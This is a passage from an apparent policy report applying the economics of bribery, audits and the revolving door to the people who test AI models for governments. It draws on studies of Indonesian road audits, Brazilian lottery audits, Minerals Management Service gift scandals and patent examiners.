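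If the worker can secretly pay the engineer, the two of them do best when the engineer reports few faults and they share the worker's higher pay. In this extreme case the reports contain no information, and the owner might as well not employ an engineer. Most government testers, like the engineer, earn a fixed salary that doesn't depend on their findings, which removes the reason to lie only as long as nobody else is paying them.

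The principal can do better if it later learns something about the true quality, because it can then base the supervisor's reward on that information. The pollution backchecks in Gujarat provided this kind of information. In AI it might come from a second test or from incidents after a model's release, though a lack of incidents is weak evidence that a rare danger is absent.

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied the approach to regulatory agencies and concluded that a government facing the threat of capture will reduce what interest groups have at stake in regulation. A firm pays for a favour out of what it gains from the favour, so a smaller stake leaves it less to offer. For example, the government can let a firm with regulated prices keep less of the profit from cutting its costs, but this also gives the firm less reason to cut them. In AI,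 a government could replace a single pass-or-fail decision with several stages of release, so that less money depended on any one report. The trade-off would be similar, because a developer would gain less from making its model safe enough for the final stage.

Officials who can invent evidence, and not only hide it, can also extort money by threatening a harsh report. A developer with a safe model might then have to pay to avoid a false finding. Tirole mentions a similar danger in workplaces, where a supervisor with the power to dismiss people could use it for blackmail. Evidence is harder to invent when others can rerun the test. A tester could still leave out a transcript in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent, but would find it hard to fake one.

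### The smallest bribe worth taking

Suppose a developer offers an official a bribe b to hide a bad result. Let q be the chance that someone catches the official, and L the official's loss in that event, including salary, pension, fines, prison and reputation. The official expects to gain b and to lose qL, and so comes out ahead if

b > qL.

With invented figures of q = 5% and L = $4 million, the smallest bribe worth taking is $200,000, or about $211,000 if the authorities would also confiscate the bribe. A clean report might be worth $50 million to the firm, which is what a developer expecting $600 million a year from a new model would take in by launching a month earlier. Any payment between $200,000 and $50 million would leave both sides better off.

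The condition includes only financial factors. Many officials would refuse any sum, so the condition measures the size of the temptation but not how many people give in to it.

Higher pay raises L, because a dismissed official loses a better-paid job. But to make a $50 million bribe unattractive at q = 5%, L would have to reach $1 billion. Spread over a twenty-year career, the salary would have to exceed what the official could earn elsewhere by about $50 million a year, five times the budget of the US testing centre. Better detection alone wouldn't be enough either, because even if the authorities caught every corrupt official, the smallest bribe worth taking would be only $4 million.

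A penalty on the firm works on the other side of the bargain. If the firm loses K when someone discovers the bribe, it will pay at most its gain V minus the expected penalty, V − qK. No bribe can then satisfy both sides if

V < q(L + K).

K would have to exceed $996 million to prevent a deal at q = 5%, but only $96 million at q = 50%. Detection and penalties on firms are therefore each weak without the other.

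| Situation | Least the officials would accept | Most the firm would pay |
|---|---|---|
| One official, q = 5%, L = $4 million | $0.2 million | $50 million |
| Higher pay doubles L to $8 million | $0.4 million | $50 million |
| q rises to 50% | $2 million | $50 million |
| Four officials must sign the report | $0.8 million | $50 million |
| q is 50% and the firm loses $100 million if caught | $2 million | Nothing |

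Requiring four signatures helps because the firm must approach more officials, any of whom might report the offer. In the table, the requirement has almost no effect, because it leaves out this risk and the firm can pay all four. Suppose 30% of officials would report the offer, and the firm can't tell which. Approaching one official succeeds 70% of the time, but approaching four succeeds with all of them only 24% of the time. Ignoring the cost of the bribes and the risk of discovery later, the penalty needed to make the attempt unprofitable is about $117 million when one person signs and about $16 million when four do.

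That advantage shrinks if the firm knows whom to ask. Tirole points out that nobody can enforce a corrupt agreement in court, so the parties rely on trust, which grows with repeated dealings. He also expects most hidden rewards to be non-monetary, such as favours, affection and respect, because cash is easier to use as evidence. A developer's staff who have worked with the same testers for years would have a fair idea of who might welcome a favour.

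### Audits that reduced corruption

If auditors take bribes, more audits may only move money from the people who steal it to the auditors. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment on this in 608 Javanese villages, each about to surface a road under a national programme whose grants were typically about $8,800. After the award but before building began, some villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, learned that the government's audit agency would certainly examine their project, up from the usual chance of about 4%. The auditors were to read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

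He measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He used this information to estimate what each road had cost, and counted the difference between that estimate and the village's accounts as missing money. He also had four short test roads built to learn how much material is lost in honest construction.

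In villages told to expect an audit, 19.2% of the reported spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 27.7% in other villages. The estimated reduction ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and Olken puts it at about 8. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction, since villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit.

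So the audits worked in a country with a great deal of corruption. Olken also checked the auditors against his engineers and concluded that they were "not completely corrupt". The engineers found less money missing where the auditors gave better marks for administration, but the auditors' marks for the physical state of the road did not predict missing money. Most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure, such as a badly kept ledger or a purchase without proper tendering, and would rarely lead to a conviction. About a fifth of the money still disappeared in audited villages. The experiment does not show whether a few auditors took bribes to overlook problems.

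Some of the corruption may also have changed form. The auditors checked the accounts and the construction site but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials 8 points more likely. They may have been good workers, but Olken thinks favouritism is the likelier explanation, partly because officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs. If an AI testing body watched closely only for cash bribes, favours might replace them in the same way.

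Brazil has tried audits on a much larger scale. In 2003 its comptroller-general began auditing how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. By February 2015 the programme had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities undergoing their first audit with others that had been through one before. Because a lottery had picked both groups, the comparison isolates the effect of the earlier audit. Those audited before had about 8% less corruption, and the earlier audit made later legal action 20% more likely. In the paper's model, 72% of the reduction in corruption comes from mayors' fear of legal consequences.

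The Brazilian auditors had several of the protections that the bribery model supports. They won their jobs in competitive examinations, earned high salaries and worked in teams of 10 to 15. The central office randomly chose the projects they examined, and they needed its approval to add another. But every team had these protections, so the study can't show how much any of the protections contributed to honest reports.

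Its measure of corruption is also weaker than Olken's, because it comes from the auditors' reports. Corruption would appear to fall if mayors learned to hide it better or auditors became more lenient. Avis and colleagues tested whether mayors had learned to hide it and found no evidence that they had. They also cite earlier work by two of them that found no sign of auditors manipulating reports. Independent measurements like those of Olken's engineers would be more convincing than either check.

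### What inspectors' discretion is worth

When Brazil picks municipalities to audit by lottery, officials have little to sell, since a mayor gains nothing by befriending someone who can't choose where to go. Tirole predicted that organisations worried about collusion would rely on impersonal rules for this reason, though such rules also prevent officials from using what they know.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, estimated what is lost when a regulator can't choose which plants to inspect. Working with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, they doubled the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more often. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator had planned itself.

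When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it concentrates on those it expects to be the dirtiest. These may get ten visits a year, while half of all plants get less than one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though its information about the plants is poor.

The study doesn't measure bribery, so it doesn't show whether the inspectors were corrupt. Some may have spared a friend's factory, but the inspectors' choices still did more good on average than choosing factories by lottery. Discretion can therefore be worth keeping even though it allows inspectors to do favours.

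The same trade-off arises in AI testing. A fixed list of tests gives a corrupt tester little room to help a developer. But the developer can prepare for those tests, and they will miss dangers the list's writers didn't think of. An experienced tester who notices something odd should be free to pursue it. One compromise is to let testers choose most of their tests, but require them to record why they dropped any and have someone else repeat a random sample.

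### Gifts at the Minerals Management Service

The best-documented example in this section of officials accepting favours from companies they oversaw comes from the Minerals Management Service, a US Interior Department agency. It inspected offshore oil platforms and collected the government's royalties on oil and gas.

Don Howard, a regional supervisor in its New Orleans office, accepted gifts worth about $6,678 from Rowan, a drilling contractor, between August 2004 and July 2006, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010). They included a fishing trip, two hunting trips with travel on a company plane, and meals. After Hurricane Rita sank one of Rowan's rigs in September 2005, Howard wrote a letter directing the company to salvage it. The investigators called the letter improper and said Rowan had apparently asked for it. The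 letter seemed integral to Rowan's attempt to collect $90 million in insurance.

If the letter was in return for the gifts, they cost Rowan less than one ten-thousandth of the sum it was trying to collect. The order of events doesn't prove an exchange, and prosecutors charged Howard only with leaving a gift off his financial disclosure form. The agency dismissed him in January 2007. He pleaded guilty the next year, and a court gave him one year of probation, a $3,000 fine and 100 hours of community service. Losing his job was probably the larger part of L.

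The same report describes the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where inspectors had long accepted lunches, hunting and fishing trips, and entry to shooting contests from oil and gas companies. Two of them flew on a private plane to a college football game with an oil company foreman. The district manager explained that inspectors and company staff came from the same towns and that some had been friends since childhood, the sort of long relationship that worried Tirole.

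An e-mail exchange comes closest to showing that gifts affected inspections. Someone at an oil company asked an inspector whether he ever took bribes. The inspector replied that he accepted "gifts" from certain people, whom he described as "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". When investigators later asked him about this, he said he might have been referring to a shooting event. He denied ever receiving a gift in exchange for neglecting his duties. Other inspectors also denied that gifts had changed their decisions.

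Two more allegations led nowhere definite:

- A source said that company staff had filled in inspection forms in pencil for inspectors to go over in ink. Investigators looked at 556 files, found a few with a mixture of pencil and ink, and could not tell whether any were fraudulent.
- One inspector inspected four platforms operated by Island Operating Company while negotiating a job there, and reported no violations. He had reported 16 in 47 earlier inspections of the company's platforms. At that rate, four inspections without a violation would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, assuming that violations occur independently. His conflict of interest was plain, but four inspections are too few to show leniency.

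The office's paperwork would not have revealed the problem, because only one person reported any gifts or paid travel on the disclosure forms filed between 2005 and 2009, even though employees in the Gulf region received ethics training every year. The gifts appear to have declined drastically after Howard's dismissal. Much of the evidence for this comes from employees who had an interest in saying they had stopped taking gifts, but a decline fits the model, since seeing a senior colleague lose his job would make employees think punishment more likely.

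The Inspector General released the report in May 2010, a month after the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. It covers earlier conduct and doesn't link the gifts to the disaster. Nobody reinspected the platforms, so the report doesn't show how many violations inspectors had overlooked.

Gifts were common on the agency's commercial side too. One programme took oil and gas from companies in place of cash royalties and sold them. Between 2002 and 2006, 19 of its employees, about a third of the staff, accepted gifts from the industry, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *MMS Oil Marketing Group* (2008). Two of them accepted gifts on at least 135 occasions. The documented gifts to the nine employees whom investigators examined closely came to less than $7,000 altogether. Because these employees sold oil, their behaviour is evidence about the agency's culture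 rather than its platform inspections.

Many of them believed that the ethics rules did not suit their unusual role, and that they had to socialise to gather "market intelligence". But when investigators asked company representatives about the social events, one replied, "It was about the skiing". Representatives of a major oil company also said that Energy Department officials routinely declined meals and other gifts. AI testers could make a similar argument for socialising, because they need to know things that only developers' engineers can tell them, but they can talk to those engineers without accepting meals from them.

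Favours in the programme were also hard to detect. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Minerals Management Service Royalty-In-Kind Oil Sales Process* (2008) found that staff had modified oil sale contracts without clear criteria. When an agency hasn't written down how it makes decisions, an outsider can't easily tell a favour from an ordinary judgement.

### Bribery at the AI testing bodies

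As of early December 2026, no case of an official taking a bribe, proven or charged, is publicly known at the US testing centre, the UK AI Security Institute or the EU AI Office. These bodies are young and small, and for most of their existence developers had little to gain from buying a report. Developers now have more to gain, because a technical opinion that prevents or ends a measure like the export controls of June 2026 could be very valuable to them.

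The cases at the Minerals Management Service came to light because a regional director reported Howard, an anonymous writer contacted prosecutors and a confidential source described the royalty programme. An AI testing body would probably depend on similar tips and would need someone independent to receive them. The Commerce Department's inspector general could investigate the US testing centre, but inspectors general can also come under political pressure. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Interior Department's.

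### Shares and waivers

An official may also own shares in a company whose product the agency tests. If the law allows the holding, the official faces no penalty for it, so qL is zero and even a small gain can matter. Suppose a tester who used to work for a developer still has $1 million of its shares. A clean finding that raised the share price by 5% would make the tester's holding worth $50,000 more. Shares in a competitor could instead make the tester too harsh.

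US criminal law bars executive-branch officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or a child under 18. The ban doesn't apply to the president or vice-president. Regulations exempt some holdings, including up to $15,000 of listed shares in a company directly involved in the matter and any amount in a diversified mutual fund. Former employees of an unlisted AI developer often own shares in it, and the $15,000 exemption doesn't cover those shares.

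The official's superiors can also grant a waiver if they decide the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. This gives some discretion to people who may want the official in the job. A minister who appointed an adviser for political reasons is badly placed to judge whether the adviser's investments matter.

David Sacks, a technology investor, received two such waivers in 2025, one for AI and one for cryptocurrency, while he was the White House's chief adviser on both. He continued to work at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. According to the waivers, he had sold, or was selling, most of the relevant assets. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial filings, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the newspaper's suggestion that he was benefiting from his position, and his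 spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules.

The number of companies is a poor measure of how much money was at stake, and many software companies now have some tie to AI. It's also unclear which way these interests would bias an audit. A software company that buys access to a model may want it on sale quickly, while one that competes with the model's developer may want it delayed. Sacks held no post at the testing centre, and there is no public evidence that his investments affected a test. His case does show that the administration let people with a financial interest in AI set its policy.

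The most senior American officials disclose their finances publicly, but most other staff who have to report theirs do so confidentially. A journalist can therefore look up what an agency's head owns, but seldom what the people who run the tests or write the safety reports own. The agency's ethics office has to check the confidential forms, and at the Minerals Management Service the forms did not reliably show what staff had accepted.

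Selling shares in an AI developer is better than disclosing them. US tax law makes selling easier by letting most officials postpone capital gains tax when they sell to avoid a conflict of interest. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly. Until the sale goes through, an agency can keep the official from testing models made by that developer or its competitors, though with so few frontier developers, that might leave the official with little to test.

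### Political donations

Political donations go to politicians and their supporters, not to testers, so they could affect an audit only through the methods of political control described earlier. American companies can't give directly to federal candidates, but they and their executives can give unlimited sums to outside political funds known as super PACs.

Political donations from AI companies and their leaders far exceed the US testing centre's budget. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to federal election records. That would fund the centre for two and a half years. Meta, Amazon, Google and Nvidia each gave $1 million to the fund for Trump's second inauguration, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $1 million of his own money. Elon Musk, whose company xAI has agreed to government tests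 of its models, spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections.

Other money went to political groups trying to influence AI rules. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation of AI and announced more than $100 million in funding in August 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both sides can say they are promoting policies they believe in, and a developer may sincerely support rules that also burden its competitors more than itself.

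These records show who had reason to expect officials to listen to them, but not that anyone received a better audit. OpenAI, whose president was a major donor, got milder treatment than Anthropic in June 2026. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, or its alleged refusal to withdraw its model, could explain the difference on its own.

Some evidence also suggests that donations don't reliably protect donors. Amazon and Google, both major investors in Anthropic, had donated to the inauguration, yet the government still restricted Anthropic's models. When Musk and Trump quarrelled publicly in June 2025, Trump threatened to end the government contracts of Musk's companies. To learn whether donations affect audits, researchers would need to compare similar findings about donors and non-donors, but the US testing centre has published too few evaluations of American models for that.

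## Why auditors may hope to work for the firms they test

An official who would turn down a fishing trip from a developer may still hope to work for that developer one day. There is usually nothing wrong with that, but if the official believes a lenient report would improve the chance of a job, the developer influences the report without paying or promising anything.

### A reward without an agreement

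Brezis and Weiss (1997) called a job after public office an "implicit bribe" if it pays more than the official could otherwise earn. Unlike a cash bribe, which both sides have to discuss, a job can come years after the decision without anyone mentioning it beforehand. It is also usually legal, though agreeing to trade it for a finding would be ordinary bribery.

A tester who hides a bad result can't make the developer keep an unspoken promise of a job. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that firms overcome this problem because hiring is public. If a firm has visibly hired lenient officials before, current officials have reason to expect the same. A firm can't advertise its bribes without risking an investigation. If anyone objects to a hire, the firm can reply that it wanted the person's skills, which will often be true.

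In their model, the promise is believable only if the firm deals with the agency repeatedly and cares enough about the future. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tester has a 50% chance each year of finding something a developer would pay $50 million to keep out of a report, and that rewarding the tester with a job costs the developer $1 million more than hiring somebody else. Breaking the promise saves that $1 million once. Keeping it preserves an arrangement worth an average of $24.5 million a year, which is 50% of the $49 million left after the cost of the reward. The developer therefore gains by keeping its word if it expects even one more year of tests. If it will never deal with the agency again, it gains by breaking the promise, so testers have no reason to expect a reward.

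Whistleblower protection and scrutiny of meetings can deter bribery because a bribe needs an explicit agreement. They do little to deter firms from rewarding auditors with later jobs, which both sides can expect without ever discussing them. De Chiara and Schwarz warn that stopping bribes may lead firms to use jobs instead. The lack of any known bribery case at the AI testing bodies is therefore little reassurance that the hope of a later job doesn't influence their auditors.

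### What firms hire former officials for

Whether hope of a job makes a tester lenient depends on what the tester thinks employers want. Economists have proposed three main answers.

| What firms hire for | What a hopeful tester does | Likely effect on findings |
|---|---|---|
| Past leniency | Goes easy on likely employers | Too mild, for those firms in particular |
| Skill | Learns more, looks harder, perhaps shows off | More accurate, or too harsh |
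| Inside knowledge | Makes rules and tests complicated | No fixed direction, but harder for outsiders to check |

Most people who worry about the revolving door, the movement of staff between agencies and the firms they oversee, have the leniency theory in mind. It predicts that officials treat likely employers more gently than other firms. Leniency towards every firm would be weaker evidence for the theory, because the official might just be a lenient person.

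Hoping to work for a firm can make an auditor do a better job if firms hire for skill. *"Revolving Doors" and Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1992) gives two reasons. Officials who learn about an industry to get a job there can also become better at regulating it, and they may regulate more aggressively to show a future employer how much they know. An AI tester who found a jailbreak that the developer's own staff had missed, for example, would give the developer strong evidence of their skill.

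Che also argues that even officials who hope to be paid to hide problems may be useful. They have to find a problem before they can offer to hide it, so they search harder, and if the corrupt deal then falls through, the government benefits from the search. Collusion may therefore not always leave the government worse off, though this would be a poor basis for running a safety agency.

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2011), in *Credit Ratings Accuracy and Analyst Incentives*, modelled private rating agencies whose analysts may leave to work for banks. In their model, ratings become more accurate when banks are more profitable, presumably because richer banks offer better jobs and analysts work harder to become skilled enough to get them. But accuracy can rise or fall as departures become more likely, and the agency loses the skills of analysts who leave. The model suggests that a boom in AI could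 make testers more accurate, provided developers hire for accuracy.

Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, gives a different defence of later jobs, which is that they can help utilities trust their regulators. A utility may hold back from investing if it doesn't trust the regulator to treat it fairly afterwards. Repeated dealings, in which each side responds to what the other did before, can support that trust, and in Salant's model staggered terms and later jobs in the industry help. Similar trust might persuade an AI developer to give testers deeper access to its models, but it could also make the testers reluctant to disappoint the developer.

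In the third theory, officials make the system complicated and later sell their knowledge of it. Brezis (2017), in *Legal Conflicts of Interest of the Revolving Door*, calls this knowledge "bureaucratic capital". Officials build it by adding rules and cultivating good relations with junior staff. They know where the loopholes are because they designed the rules. This is legal and does not require favouring any particular firm. Brezis considers the extra complexity a waste for society, but thinks governments tolerate it because the prospect of profiting later attracts able people to badly paid public jobs.

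In AI testing, the equivalent would be an evaluation procedure so complicated that only the people who wrote it can predict what will pass. The findings could be fair, but outside researchers would struggle to check them, and smaller developers might have to hire a former tester to pass. Secrecy has the same effect. The American framework for voluntary testing before release was still secret in October 2026, which made anyone who had read it more valuable to developers, whatever the government's reasons for withholding it.

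Inside knowledge can also spoil later audits. A former tester who remembers the questions in a private benchmark could help a developer train its model for them. The next audit would then make the model look safer than it is, even if everyone still at the agency was honest.

These theories make different predictions about who leaves and when. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, reason that if banks rewarded leniency, fewer regulators should leave for banks when enforcement is strict. If banks paid for knowledge of complicated rules, more people should both join and leave the regulators at such times. Departures would also rise if regulators were strict to show their skill, so data on departures alone can't distinguish this theory from the one about complicated rules.

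The theories can also be true of the same company. A developer's policy department may want someone with friends in government, while its security team wants the person who found the flaws in its last model. Testers would then face different incentives depending on which department they hoped to join.

### What a lenient report is worth to the tester

As with a bribe, let q be the chance of getting caught and L the loss that follows. If leniency raises a tester's chance of getting a job by a, and the job is worth W more than the tester's next best option, leniency pays if

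aW > qL.

If leniency adds 5 percentage points to a tester's chance of a job worth $1 million more, it is worth $50,000 to the tester on average. If it also carries a 1% chance of losing $2 million in salary, pension and reputation, that risk costs $20,000 on average, which leaves an expected gain of $30,000. With the other figures unchanged, the tester would lose on average if leniency added less than 2 points to the chance of the job.

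The incentive reverses if developers prefer to hire strict examiners. If leniency lowers the chance of the job by 5 percentage points, the tester loses $50,000 in expected earnings as well as the $20,000, and is $70,000 worse off than with an honest report. The danger then is that the tester exaggerates problems. If an exaggerated finding looked like skill and raised the chance of the job by 5 points, it would be worth $50,000 before any penalty. This may be the smaller danger, because a developer has engineers who know the model and is therefore more likely than a minister to see through an exaggeration.

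A tester who finds a serious flaw in one developer's model may be hired by a competitor, even if the developer whose model failed the audit seems unlikely to hire someone whose report cost it money. The finding shows competitors what the tester could do for them.

Few people would knowingly falsify a safety report for an expected gain of $30,000. The incentive probably matters more in close calls, when a tester must choose between two defensible ways of wording a conclusion, or decide whether to spend another week on an attack that nearly worked. Nobody gets dismissed for choosing the milder of two reasonable sentences, so q is close to zero, and even a small value of a can change the tester's decision, which the tester may not notice.

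Testers' beliefs about hiring affect their findings, whether or not those beliefs are right. If testers wrongly think that developers punish strictness, they will be lenient even though it doesn't help them get hired. A developer could correct this belief by publicly hiring someone who had given it a bad report.

### Few employers and rare skills

Suppose there are six developers of advanced AI, as Stein and colleagues assumed, and each has an independent 30% chance of offering a certain tester a job. The tester then has an 88% chance of at least one offer. If one developer resents a harsh report and will never make an offer, the chance falls to 83%, which is the 5-point loss in the example above.

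| Possible employers | Chance of an offer from each | Chance of at least one offer | Points lost by offending one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 99.9% | 0.03 |
| 6 | 30% | 88% | 5 |
| 2 | 30% | 51% | 21 |
| 6 | 80% | Over 99.9% | 0.03 |

A bank examiner who annoys one bank can apply to hundreds of others, but someone whose main skill is testing the most advanced AI models has far fewer possible employers. If there are only two, offending one lowers the tester's chance of getting a job by 21 percentage points.

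Rare skills can strengthen a tester's incentive to avoid offending developers, because they raise the salary on offer and may be of little use outside a few firms. But the last row of the table shows that a tester whom every developer badly wants loses almost nothing by offending one of them. The incentive is therefore strongest for testers who are good enough for developers to consider hiring but easy to replace.

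The calculation assumes that developers decide independently. If their staff talk to each other and agree that a tester is "difficult", the tester could lose several offers over one harsh report. The report might also win the tester an offer from a competitor pleased to see its rival criticised. The calculation also counts only whether the tester gets an offer, not the salary. Competing offers usually raise the salary, so even a tester who is sure of a job could end up earning less by offending a possible bidder.

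### The difference in pay

Developers pay much more than testing bodies, although published salaries are only a rough guide to the gap. In 2025 the UK institute advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including a special allowance for technical staff. These salaries are high for the British civil service. Ordinary US federal salaries were capped at $195,200. The EU AI Office hired many of its first technical specialists as contract agents, whose basic pay starts at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances and who pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax.

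Anthropic was advertising research engineering jobs at more than $300,000 in the same period, not counting shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that shares and similar awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, more than seven times the federal ceiling. The best-paid researchers raise that average considerably, and shares in an unlisted company may turn out to be worth much less. Still, the $1 million in the example is a reasonable figure for a technical job, particularly since a tester could expect to stay for several years.

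The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) lists uncompetitive wages among three barriers to hiring AI specialists for the federal government. It suggests using existing powers to raise technical salaries and creating a reserve of specialists who could serve without interrupting their private careers. A reserve would bring in expertise cheaply, but if it supplied testers, some of them would have company jobs to return to.

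People who take public auditing jobs are probably less tempted than the pay gap suggests. Many of them could have joined a developer but chose public work for much less money, so they presumably value something else about it. But a salary that seemed adequate at 27 may seem too low when they want to buy a house in San Francisco or London.

Evidence from banking suggests that the most employable staff leave soonest. Lucca and colleagues collected more than 35,000 online CVs of current and former American bank regulators. Those with more education spent less time in regulation, because they were more likely to move to private firms. About 88% of people who started in regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. More regulators left for the private sector when the economy was strong. AI developers have been hiring during a boom,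 so an agency that tests their models should expect many of its best staff to have job offers.

### Who has moved

The best-known person to move from an AI testing body to a developer is Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which is now the US testing centre. In February 2025, about a year after her appointment, she announced that she was leaving. According to Insurance Journal (2025), she had overseen the agreements that let the institute test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Concordia's speaker biography *Elizabeth Kelly* lists her as Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, and The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* also reported her move to the company.

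This is not evidence that any finding was biased. While she was director, the institute tested an Anthropic model jointly with its British counterpart, and published the results in November 2024, but nobody has shown that the test was lenient. People who have run an AI testing body have few other places to use that experience, so moves like this would happen even if every report had been fair.

Kelly left within weeks of a change of president, which points to another cause. In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin and Wang (2024) traced the careers of people who headed 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. They found that officials were about twice as likely to move to the private sector if they didn't support the incoming president's party. Politicisation can therefore make later jobs more of an influence, because testers who expect the next government to remove them have more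 reason to think about future employers.

Public institutes also hire people who have worked at AI companies. In April 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, as the institute's head of AI safety. Collin Burns, whom the Commerce Department replaced within days in April 2026, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI.

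Senior staff don't always go on to work for a developer. Leung gave up her full-time posts for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister in 2023, did become a part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, but he had never tested a model and said he would give his pay to charity.

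A handful of names can't establish how common such moves are, and no testing body publishes where its former staff work. The larger counts cover other kinds of officials. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former chief AI officers and found that the role mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. Chief AI officers manage how a federal agency uses AI, so few of them would have judged a developer's model. If testing jobs also mostly reinforced existing careers, an agency job would often be a step in a career already heading towards industry.

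That would not remove the incentive, and it might mean that testers arrive with a future employer already in mind. Of the agency heads that Duchin and Wang studied, about 69% had worked in the private sector before their appointment and 64% worked there afterwards. Those who had come from the private sector were more than twice as likely as the others to go there after leaving.

The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, keeps a list of senior Biden administration officials who now work in the AI industry. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Revolving Door Project, 2026) included 98 people by 3 August. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) lists 22 of them at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta.

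The list is useful for names but provides little evidence about testers. The group searched for former officials at AI companies, so the list can't show what share of officials went into the industry. The group also counts chip makers, lobbying groups, consultants and venture capital firms as part of that industry. The list covers only one party's appointees. The group concedes that some career officials may have left because the Trump administration pushed them out, but argues that they could have found jobs outside AI.

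Most of the people Dardari describes worked on national security, diplomacy or the funding of chip factories, and went on to jobs in policy or government sales. Anthropic similarly lists Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, as members of its council of national security advisers. Companies evidently pay for contacts and knowledge of how government works. Officials gain these by reaching a high rank, and testing a model leniently would add little.

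Hiring former officials may also turn the next government against a firm, even if the firm hired them to gain goodwill. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic aggravated people working on AI in the Trump administration when it hired several former Biden staffers in 2025.

### Shared background

Staff can favour a firm without wanting to work for it. People who studied together, worked in the same laboratories and read the same papers tend to agree about which dangers are serious and whom to trust. Christiano, for instance, had worked at OpenAI alongside several of the people who later founded Anthropic. A tester with such a history may sincerely find a former colleague's safety argument convincing and ask fewer questions. Brezis points to a model by de Haan and Veltrop in which this sort of social identity can lead to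 regulatory capture without any reward.

A shared background can also make a tester too harsh. Several researchers have left developers after disputes about safety, and a tester who did so may expect the worst of their former employer. Or people with the same background may share a blind spot, such as worrying a great deal about engineered viruses and very little about chatbots that encourage a teenager's delusions. This would affect which tests the agency chose for every firm, so comparing how it treated different developers would not reveal the problem.

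The *Washington Examiner*'s *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes an allegation of this kind about the Biden White House. It reported that Jason Matheny, a senior adviser, brought in Benjamin Buchanan, from a research centre Matheny had founded, to help write AI policy. Both had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the newspaper said that staff Matheny hired later pushed for policies Anthropic supported. Some people called this a conflict of interest. But people who were already worried about advanced AI may have joined the government, funded research and founded Anthropic because of that worry, which would explain their agreement without a financial motive. The article also concerns policy, not the testing of models.

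In principle, researchers could distinguish the two kinds of bias by looking at testers who don't plan to work for a developer, such as those close to retirement. If hope of a job causes the leniency, these testers should be stricter than their younger colleagues. If the leniency comes from a shared background, they should be about as lenient as colleagues with the same background, and banning testers from later working for a developer would not make them stricter.

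## What studies of examiners and inspectors have measured

Researchers need records of individual decisions, who made them and where those people worked next to learn whether the hope of a job changes an official's findings. Such records exist for patent offices, credit rating agencies and courts. The results seem to conflict, because some people favoured the firms that later hired them while others were unusually tough or accurate before they left.

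### Patent examiners and their later employers

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention gets a patent and how much the patent covers. Most applications come from law firms acting for inventors, and those firms like to hire former examiners. After two years an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 at 2024 rates, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000. The cover sheet of each letter from the office names both the examiner and the law firm, so each knows who the other is. Supervisors must approve the examiners' decisions, but mostly do so with little checking.

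Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them. They then used the public register of patent agents and attorneys to find out where former examiners went. Examiners who later became patent agents or attorneys had handled 7% of the applications.

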